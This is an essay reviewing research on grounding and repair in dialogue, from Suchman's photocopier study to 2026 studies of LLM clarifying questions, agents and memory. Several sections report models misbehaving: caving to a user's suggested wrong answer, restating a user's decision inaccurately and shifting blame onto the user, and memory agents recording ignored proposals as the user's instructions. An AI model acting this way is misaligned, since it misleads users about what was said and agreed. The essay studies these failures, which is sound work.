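Nobody can tell from the recording what Mary had in mind when she mentioned the plate in the cupboard. When one party is a simple machine, this difficulty remains only for the person, because the machine's designers can list everything it registers. Suchman (1985) used this to study misunderstandings between people and a photocopier in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a report from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that became a book in 1987. She filmed first-time users and set out what they said and did beside what the copier detected at the same moment.

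### The wrong cover

The copier was large and complicated, and it came with an "expert help system", a program that showed instructions on a screen. The user first answered questions about the job, and the program selected a plan based on the answers. Sensors then detected when somebody opened or shut a cover or put paper in a tray. After each change, the program checked the plan backwards from the last step until it reached one that still needed doing, then displayed the instructions for that step.

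A user called Jean and her partner wanted two-sided copies of pages from a journal. They had to lift a large section of the machine called the Bound Document Aid, lay the journal on the glass underneath, and slide a small cover over it. The screen said, "Slide the document cover left over your original, until it latches." They took the document cover to be the whole section they had just lifted. Jean said, "it said left, though", but they shut the section anyway. The screen changed, and Jean concluded that her partner must have done it correctly. Her partner said, "I didn't slide anything firmly to the left, I just banged it down."

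| What the pair did | What the machine registered | What the screen showed next |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted the Bound Document Aid | Aid open | How to place the journal and close the cover |
| Shut the whole aid, thinking it was the cover | Aid shut | How to lift the aid, since copying a journal requires it to be open |
| Reread the instructions and lifted the aid again | Aid open | How to place the journal and close the cover |
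| Found the small cover and slid it left | Cover closed | "Start" |

The machine could not detect Jean's doubt about the word "left", which would have prompted anyone in the room to look again. It registered only that the aid was shut, which had a single meaning in the program's plan. Jean and her partner could see that the screen had changed but not why, and they took the new display as approval. A human instructor would have said, "No, I mean the little one inside," which is third-position repair. The copier responded at the same point, but its response did not indicate that they had misunderstood.

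Suchman found that users brought expectations from conversation to the copier's screen. They took a new instruction to mean that they had done the last step correctly, and no change to mean that they hadn't finished it. They took a repeated instruction to mean that they should do the step again or had done it wrong. But the copier also repeated instructions when users had unknowingly undone a step, which has no counterpart in conversation. Another user caught in the same loop thought the machine wanted the document better positioned on the glass, although it could not detect the document's position.

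The design sometimes made the copier look perceptive. When Jean and her partner found that their journal was larger than standard paper, they set up the job again with a reduction, and the screen went straight to "Start", as a helpful person would have done. The program had no record of the first attempt and skipped ahead because a cover was shut.

Some misunderstandings never showed on the screen. Two other users, who wanted four copies of a document of several pages, put only the first page in the feeder. The machine made four copies of it. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, and looked at the display, which showed that the copies were made. She took this as a yes. Then she put in the second page, and the users waited for the machine, which was still waiting for someone to empty the feeder.

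Telephone systems that recognised speech also failed to detect when a conversation was going wrong, and their designers tried to predict it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) describes a call-routing system from 2007 that forecast which calls would break down and transferred those callers to a human operator before they gave up.

### Fewer questions, longer answers

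A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates text in response to what a user types. It would have received Jean's remark about "left", so its failures can't all be explained by a lack of access to what people say. Researchers have asked whether models check that they have understood, as people do.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 typed conversations in which one person offered another emotional support, taught them English or asked them to donate to charity. At each of that person's turns, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote the next message in that person's place. The researchers then counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and bare acknowledgements such as "I see".

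On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these. Follow-up questions appeared in 28% of supporters' messages and 11% of the model's. None of the model's messages in the support or charity conversations contained a clarifying question. In one lesson, a student explained that she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" The model's reply congratulated her and told her it was a big responsibility. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that such models presume common ground instead of building it.

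This result comes from GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 of 2023, which did little better, and both are several generations behind. It also depends on how the researchers counted. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, and a model that writes a paragraph each time will rarely produce one. The researchers attributed part of the gap to preference training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, but their figures are mixed. In one open model, preference training lowered follow-up questions from 20% of messages to 16% and raised acknowledgements from 12% to 19%. The clearer loss was in timing, with slightly less agreement between where the model used grounding acts and where people had used them.

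In 2025, Shaikh and colleagues studied what happens when people use language models for their own purposes. They sampled logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and compared them with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, and users asked nearly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as models did.

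These ratios suggest that models leave nearly all the checking to the user, but people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The amount of repair users had to do differed more. They repaired a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns to a model, compared with 3% when a person was answering, and reworded a request in 5%, compared with 4%. The tasks were not the same, so some of this may reflect harder requests. Models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. A long answer that covers several readings of a request can make a clarifying question unnecessary, but the user then has to find the part she wanted.

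The 2025 study also found that models acknowledged too much, the opposite of the earlier result. This time the researchers counted as an acknowledgment any phrase that claimed understanding or repeated the request, such as "I can help you write a story". Traum's doubts about repetition as evidence of understanding apply here. A user who relies on such phrases may be surprised to get a story about the wrong thing.

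Trouble tended to continue once it had started. The chance that a user's next turn would be a repair or something like it rose from 12% initially to 30% after one such turn. An early failure may cause later ones, or some requests may be difficult throughout. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour, having given up on repair in the earlier session.

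### "Are you sure?"

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how models respond when a user questions an answer. They gave five models 2,511 answerable arithmetic problems and 2,600 unanswerable ones. In one unanswerable problem, Faye puts -6 crayons in each of 16 rows, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that she has -96 crayons.

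The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that the specific answer it gave was correct, or suggested a different answer by asking "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the problems.

| Model | Right on problems with an answer | Recognised problems without one | Kept a right answer when challenged | Replaced a wrong answer with the right one |
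|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% |

The last two columns concern problems that have an answer, and the ranges cover the three challenges. GPT-4o and Phi-4 held firm whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek's model often gave way, which helped when it was wrong but also made it abandon many right answers. Claude's share in the last column is based on very few cases, because it got only about 50 of these problems wrong.

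The suggestion of 36 had a much larger effect on the problems without an answer. Claude gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times, more than any other model, while GPT-4o gave it no more often than when nobody had mentioned it. When models answered an impossible problem with a number, they sometimes also pointed out what was wrong with the problem. Claude did so in about 70% of these answers and Phi-4 in 42%, according to a simple automatic classifier that was right three times out of four.

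Lachenmaier and colleagues call all three challenges third-position repair, which stretches the term. Annie corrected Zebrach's reading of her own words when she told him that she had meant the roads and not the shelters. A user who asks "Are you sure?" isn't correcting a misreading, and may have no view about the answer. So the experiment tests whether a model stands by what it has written more than whether it can recover what somebody meant. Two earlier studies that Lachenmaier and colleagues describe are closer to Annie's case. One, from 2023, found that GPT models often failed to take in a user's correction, and the other argued that ChatGPT relies on people to do the repairing.

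The results still matter for anyone who treats a model's agreement as settling something. When a model accepts 36 as the answer to a problem that has none, its acceptance is as poor evidence as a tired suspect's "yes" to an officer's version. A model's refusal to change its answer isn't much better evidence if it also refuses when it is wrong. Some of these models now have successors. Lachenmaier and colleagues could not test every model, but they don't expect this to weaken much their main conclusion that current models consistently struggle with basic repair.

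### The spiral and the checkerboard

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) adapted the kind of matching task in which partners once named Tangram figures. Forty people each worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by typing. The Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the Worker had to build it from 24 pieces that were easy to confuse. Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress with each message the Worker sent. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, which reused the same pieces in new arrangements.

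Pairs with the shared view built the exact pattern significantly more often. In earlier experiments, human partners without a shared view compensated by describing pieces more fully and checking more. People working with GPT-4.1 without the shared view used about as many words as pairs with it, and asked for or made fewer clarifications and repairs. In one exchange, a person who could not see the target asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the current progress and went on to the next piece, and a few answers like that might well lead a person to stop asking.

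Pairs did not get more accurate over the four puzzles either. Human Helpers with a shared view shortened their instructions, as Clark's directors had, and wrote "the checkerboard" once it was clear which piece that was. The model kept writing descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". Some people did adopt one convention from the model. The software that let it move pieces numbered each one, the model mentioned these numbers in its messages, and people began to write things like "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers were short and exact, but people had to look them up or remember them, so they mainly saved effort for the model.

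The model also failed to carry corrections forward. A person asked it to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. When the person asked for the same piece in the next puzzle, the model placed it without rotating it, and the person had to ask for the rotation again. A human Worker might have made the same mistake once, since the pattern had changed, but would probably have asked.

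Poelitz and colleagues stress that they tested a single model, and each version of the task had only ten people in each role. They also had no human pairs doing the same typed puzzles, so they compared their results with those of older experiments, most of which used speech. The benchmark has a clear advantage over counting questions and acknowledgements because it checks whether the pair has put the right pieces in the right places. A model can write "Great, the spiral is now at the top left" because such phrases are common in its training data, even if the spiral is somewhere else.

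### When the record is wrong

In all these cases, somebody could notice a sign of the misunderstanding, such as the screen going back a step or the piece lying the wrong way round. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a kind of error that is harder to catch, in which a model misstates what somebody said earlier and presents its version as what they had agreed.

During a frustrating programming session, Bensen told a model that in some better future they would build back into a software framework and unify the work with it, but that today he had to escape the loop they were in. The model replied, "Got it. That's the right call today," and set out a plan with no abstractions and "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen had only postponed the unification, but the model listed it among the things to reject. In the second case, he and a model had written a document together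 over many turns, and he asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology. The model answered that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section", leaving out its own part in the writing once responsibility was in question.

Third-position repair depends on the reply revealing the misunderstanding, as Zebrach's pointing at shelters did. A reply that starts with "Got it" and appears to repeat the user's own decision shows no obvious sign of one. To correct it, the user has to notice the change, decide that it matters, and reopen something the reply has treated as settled. If she doesn't, later turns build on the new version. Therapists and interviewers also change what people have said when they restate it, but they usually give the person a chance to disagree. The model moved straight from its restatement to a plan and did not ask Bensen whether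 the restatement was right.

A written chat, unlike most talk, preserves the original words, so a user can scroll back and compare. Bensen points out that people seldom do this. They also often deal with a long, muddled session by having the model summarise it and starting a new session with only the summary. The new record then no longer contains the trouble source, much as a police report can give a court a suspect's "own words" without the question that produced them.

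The evidence for this is thin. Both cases come from Bensen's own sessions, and he judged them alone. He then showed the first exchange to models from ten families in 40 scripted sessions, and none identified the reversal without help. He takes this as a sign that the error is well hidden. The exchange may also be less clear than he thinks, because "no 'later we'll unify'" could just mean that today's plan leaves unification out, which is what he had asked for. The second case is clearer, since "we" became "you".

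Other work suggests that errors of this type are likely, though it doesn't show how common they are. Bensen summarises a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, which found that models became more than twice as unreliable when a user's instructions arrived bit by bit over several turns. Once a model had made a wrong assumption, it rarely recovered. Liu and colleagues argued in 2026 that this happens because models fall back on what most users would want when a request is ambiguous, not because they lack ability, and that making models larger strengthens this tendency.

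### Whether a model can be held to what it accepted

A model's reply shows how it interpreted the user's message, and the user can correct that interpretation in her next turn. In this respect, the claim that replies are evidence of understanding applies to models as well as people. There is disagreement about whether a model can also be one of the parties who settle what was meant.

Those who doubt that a machine can settle meaning with a person can point to how much of the interpreting the human does. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman discusses an experiment by Garfinkel in which students asked someone they believed was a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students still found advice in them. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper purpose. Suchman uses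 this to explain the success of DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which gave people the impression of talking to a therapist because they read a pattern into its replies. The argument is much weaker against current models, because their answers depend closely on the question and a score of 97% on arithmetic problems can't come from luck.

Models also do things that look like making and keeping agreements. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, bargain over a limited stock of resources, such as wood and stone, that each needed for private projects. The two models exchanged up to five messages each and then ordered at the same moment, without being bound by what they had said. If their orders together exceeded the stock, neither got anything.

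Where the two sides' interests clashed most, pairs that could talk earned 63% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that couldn't. This suggests that what the models wrote to each other affected what they then did. But pairs often missed the best division, even though each model could find it when working alone with full information. They ordered too much in about 16% of rounds, and Yao and colleagues say one cause is that models lost track of commitments from one turn to the next.

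Both sides can use these results. On Geurts's account, a commitment doesn't depend on private belief, so a model that buys what it promised to buy has kept its commitment whether or not it believes anything. The opponent will answer that a commitment needs more than a good chance of the right behaviour. When Barry agreed to work on the draft with Evelyn, he would have owed her an explanation if he had stayed at home. A user who points out that a model has dropped an agreed constraint will probably get an apology and a corrected version. But the model loses nothing by apologising, and no commitment remains to hold it to in a new session without a record of the old one.

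The two sides are partly talking about different things. One is reliability, which varies a good deal between models and may improve, and the other is answerability, which better performance wouldn't by itself supply. Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, describes the designer's aim as making a machine behave in ways that are "accountably rational", meaning reasonable or intelligible to others. A machine can be accountable in that sense without being someone people could blame.

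How people treat models also matters, because settlement depends on what the parties hold one another to. Poelitz and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment in which people made less effort to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was a machine. Many users today argue with chatbots and correct them at length, as the 2025 logs show, but they also leave sessions in ways that would be rude with a colleague. When a model negotiates for someone, it is clearer who is bound. The other side will expect that person to stand by what the model accepted, so she has reason to read the record before it goes any further.

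The constitution claim, that what was meant isn't complete until the reply, can hold even if the other party isn't answerable. Suchman noticed that when one wording fails, people often try another, and that what they intend can depend on the response they got. In that sense, she writes, "our own intentions are clarified for us by the response of the other." A user who asks for a story and then says "Can you make it longer?" may have had no length in mind until she saw the first version. But she could hardly complain that the model had misunderstood her first request, because a short story was a good answer to it.

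## An assistant that asks first: what clarifying questions do to users

A user who finds a story too short can ask for a longer one in a few words. Mistakes matter more when an assistant is choosing a car or planning a trip, and some assistants now ask the user a question or two before answering. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such questions change what the user does with the answer. People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they checked the assistant's recommendation less and accepted more mistakes.

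### Two questions about a lock

The experiment's 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat in Chicago. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference the written brief left open. For the lock, one part required installation within a week but left open whether participants would install it themselves or have someone else do it.

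Half the participants got a recommendation as soon as they sent their request. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed their answers. The researchers assembled each recommendation from paragraphs they had prepared with language models and checked beforehand, so they knew exactly what was wrong with it.

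Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty recommendation might suggest a lock that the participant could fit herself, as she had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive. For people who had answered questions, one fault was in a part that a question had covered and the other was in the part that no question had. The brief stayed on the screen, so participants could find either fault by comparing the recommendation with it. They then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked what they wanted changed and wrote a request.

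| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a faulty recommendation | 38% | 30% |
| "Understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

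All these differences are statistically significant except the one in naming the fault. Some of the extra acceptance is an intended effect of the questions. People who had stated their preferences asked for a change to suit their taste after 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% for the others. But they were hardly any better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Without questions, people accepted correct recommendations more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points, and with questions by 24.

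People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when a question had touched on the faulty part. They accepted 43% when the fault was elsewhere, which is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions. Those who had answered questions also named the fault less often when a question had touched on that part, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation based on grounding. When the assistant asks a question and then writes a paragraph that follows the answer, the user has good evidence that it has understood her preference. She then treats that whole part of the decision as settled, although the exchange didn't cover the deadline. Another explanation is that the paragraph seemed tailored to her. When the assistant asked nothing, it followed one of the two preferences at random, so its text may have suited users less well and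 led them to read it more closely. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but participants who answered questions felt less need to double-check the recommendations in general, which grounding explains more easily.

Participants didn't have to use the lock themselves, and people might check more carefully if they did. Acceptance was also an imperfect sign of what people believed. In 24% of the cases where participants said afterwards that they had noticed a fault, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged.

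### What a question is worth

Engineers usually treat asking as a purchase of information. The user wants something definite, the assistant is unsure what it is, and a question is worth asking if the answer improves the result by more than it costs her to give. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, put this in two formulas:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Net value of a question = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

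Here θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is the probability the assistant gives it, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be if she did want it. V(b) is therefore the expected value of the best action given what the assistant knows now. In the second formula, y is a possible answer, p(y) is its probability, b_y is the assistant's probabilities after hearing it, and c is the user's effort.

An example adapted from Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, shows how it works. Nadia asks for a quarterly sales report without saying whether she means calendar quarters or those of the company's financial year. The assistant thinks calendar quarters are 70% likely. Suppose that the right report is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and answering a question costs her 1 point. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and asking is worth 10 −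 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. Other assumptions change the result:

| Situation | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% sure, no chance to correct | 7 | 9 |
| 95% sure, no chance to correct | 9.5 | 9 |
| 95% sure, but the wrong report does 40 points of harm | 7.5 | 9 |
| 70% sure, and Nadia corrects every wrong report | 9.4 | 9 |
| 70% sure, and Nadia catches half the wrong reports | 8.2 | 9 |

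OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask where appropriate. Its example of what can go wrong is an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files.

The last two rows count 2 points for reading and correcting a wrong report. The idea comes from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which points out that earlier methods ignored corrections, although acting and being corrected can burden the user less than asking. With these numbers, acting first is better only if Nadia catches more than five wrong reports in six. Zheng's participants fell well short of that. Those who had answered no questions asked for some change to 61% of the faulty recommendations and named the fault in 38%. A misread word may be easier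 to spot than a broken deadline, but designers can't assume that users will catch it.

Zheng's results also point to a loss that c leaves out, since c covers only the user's time and effort. Suppose that one report in five has another fault that would make it worthless, and that a question raises the share of such faults Nadia misses from 39% to 52%. Asking then loses her another 0.2 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.26 points on average, which would seldom change the decision. If the report goes straight to the board and a missed fault loses 50 points, the extra loss is 1.3 points, more than the effort of answering. Asking may still be right, but somebody then has to check the report more carefully.

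### Training models to ask

Some missing details matter much more than others. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should ask about the table before the food.

They trained a small open model to choose such questions. Starting from a very detailed description of an image, they used language models to split it into separate details, weight each by importance, remove some, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Another model played the user. It had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked, and sometimes ran out of patience. The assistant then wrote its own description and earned a reward:

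reward = total weight of the hidden details it recovered ÷ total weight of all the hidden details

If the hidden details were an oak table (weighted 0.9), a garden window (0.5) and a blue jug (0.2), an assistant that found out about the table and the jug would score 1.1 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.69. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

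Nguyen-Hien and colleagues get a model to ask good clarifying questions without training it. The model lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answers and corrections, and compares asking with acting. When an assistant cooked for users in a simulated kitchen, their method satisfied 56–59% of the users' unstated preferences. A model trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. All the users in these tests were simulated too. Programmers' assistants also have to choose between asking and acting, and *CONTRA* (2026) describes a way for them to identify the questions whose answers would change what the program does.

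In all of this work, somebody has the complete answer before the assistant asks. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses a simulated client who knows the full requirements for a piece of software and confirms or corrects the assistant's interpretations. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the answer moves the model towards the user's "true goal". The 76 people also had a picture to match. The results show that models can learn to get information from users who have it, but not that they would help a user who hasn't decided what they want.

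*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) drops part of this assumption. Its simulated users lose patience with every question and lose more when they have to reject a proposal. A question can also make them change their minds without saying so. Interaction helped the assistants, but they still did far worse than assistants with full information. However, the user's new goal comes from a set of prepared alternatives, so she always wants something definite, and the conversation doesn't help define it.

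### The same report, settled over several turns

On the interactional view, Nadia's request, the assistant's draft, her correction and the revised draft together settle what she asked for. Suppose the assistant sends a table headed "Financial-year quarters, starting in April". Nadia replies, "Yes, but I need it by region." She hadn't thought of regions until she saw the totals. The assistant splits the table, and she says, "Great, do it like this every quarter." From then on, "the quarterly report" means a table of financial-year quarters split by region, and she can fairly complain if the next one leaves the regions out.

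This doesn't require the constitution claim, because Nadia asked for a quarterly report and later added a requirement. Belle did much the same when she told Alice not to prepare anything and then mentioned coffee. But the two views lead to different advice about what the assistant should do.

Under the value-of-information account, an assistant should ask the most valuable question. "Calendar or financial-year quarters?" is a good one, because Nadia knows the answer. "By region or by product?" is worse at the start, because she would have to invent a preference and might then be held to it. A rough draft would give her something to react to instead. The formula can allow for this only if the designer includes users who have no preference yet.

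The interactional view also affects how an assistant should word its questions. Because people tend to confirm an interpretation that is offered to them, the assistant should show how the choice changes the result, for example that sales fell last quarter on one interpretation and rose on the other. Users should also be able to reject an interpretation with a single word, without losing the rest of the work.

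The views differ most over what happens after the answer. In the calculation, Nadia's "financial year" removes the uncertainty and the assistant can proceed. On the interactional view, she has settled only which quarters to use. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked, run extra checks on the parts they asked about, or ask the user afterwards to compare the plan with her requirements. They warn that just marking a topic as covered could make people check it even less. They haven't tested any of these suggestions, and asking the user to compare the plan with her requirements would take up some of the time that the questions had saved.

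### Hours between turns

Ordinary repair depends on the next turn coming quickly. Annie corrected Zebrach after he had pointed at only a few shelters. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through many actions, may work for an hour before the user sees how it interpreted her request.

Gulati and colleagues measured how such a delay affects success. They removed one piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. On one set of tasks, at least one of three attempts succeeded 80% of the time with full instructions and 40% of the time when the goal was left out. Supplying the goal after 10% of the usual actions raised success to 78%, but supplying it after 30% raised it only to 50%, and after 70% it made no difference. Information about which data to use still helped until about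 halfway.

When the models could choose whether and when to ask, they asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Studies of real use differ on how often Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 programming sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to the result, or reported a failure, after about 46% of their prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found instead that Claude Code asked for clarification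 more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request. The developers in *SWE-chat* were early adopters who work in public, whereas Anthropic drew on half a million sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Neither study shows whether the agent asked the right questions.

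The median turn in Baumann's data lasted about 20 seconds, so users could correct the agent as they went along. About one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. For those long turns, the timing results support offering a candidate reading before much work depends on it. Nadia's assistant could send the heading and a few rows, then carry on. It could also list its later assumptions separately, so that when she comes back she can reject one without throwing out the rest.

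A user's silence while an assistant works is poor evidence that she agrees, since she may be away. The risk of an unnoticed misunderstanding grows when agents pass work to one another. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who tells an assistant to write to a defence ministry without saying whether to prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more serious reading, the ministry's assistant takes the letter as an order, and the minister reads a summary that doesn't mention any doubt. Nobody along the way has occasion to ask which was meant.

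### What the assistant remembers agreeing

Many assistants now store notes from one conversation to use in later ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, give the example of an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches without consulting the user. In one version of the conversation he accepts, and in another he changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask him in the second. But an assistant that stores only the content of the proposal will treat the two cases alike.

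They built 160 such situations, each with matching histories in which the user had accepted the proposal, ignored it, revised it or limited it to certain circumstances, or in which nobody had made it. An assistant scored a point only if it acted when the user had accepted the proposal and asked when the user had ignored it. They tried four models, all small or inexpensive versions, with six ways of handling memory, and no combination scored above 23%. Access to the whole conversation didn't help much, with scores between 3% and 14%. Reminding the assistants of the proposals often made things worse. One combination acted on 26% of ignored proposals before the reminder and 53% after it.

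When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about him 86–100% of the time. Bensen's model changed what he had said in a single session, whereas these agents turned their own suggestions into the user's instructions, in notes the user may never see.

Chen and colleagues' remedy resembles a software version of the contribution model. A ledger records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, what it covers and which words show this. Before any action with consequences, the assistant checks the ledger and, if necessary, the original conversation. With the full history available, this raised one model's score from 6% to 56% and another's from 13% to 49%.

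The ledger works best when people say yes or no, but they often don't. Chen and colleagues report that in a large collection of real chats, users took up 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up 24% at all. An assistant that insists on an explicit "yes" would keep asking about things the user considers agreed. Traum's test for grounding could help. When the user's next message makes sense only if the proposal stands, the user has probably accepted it. If the user has just changed the subject, the assistant should ask before it acts.

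### When the request is already clear

A sceptic can answer that most requests need none of this. Someone who writes "convert this file to PDF" has said what she wants, and calling the result jointly settled adds nothing. Baumann's data give this some support. The most common type of user in the sessions kept a stable goal and corrected details, and users redirected the goal in only about 5–8% of sessions. Anthropic found that only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. A designer who took the interactional view too seriously might build an assistant that pesters people with possible interpretations of requests that are already clear.

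The sceptic is right that an assistant should carry out a clear request without asking first, especially if the user can easily undo the result. The data are also evidence against the idea that users typically discover what they mean through the assistant's replies. Users' frequent objections to Claude Code's work don't change this, since many are about failures rather than misunderstandings.

But the requirements in Zheng's experiment were clear too. The brief required installation within a week, and people still accepted plans that took two. However plainly they worded the request, what they had agreed to could still be in question afterwards. If the assistant then orders the lock, it could cite the user's acceptance as permission, and she could cite the deadline she had given. An assistant that interprets her acceptance narrowly will assume she agreed only to fit the lock herself, and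 will ask about the extra week before it pays.
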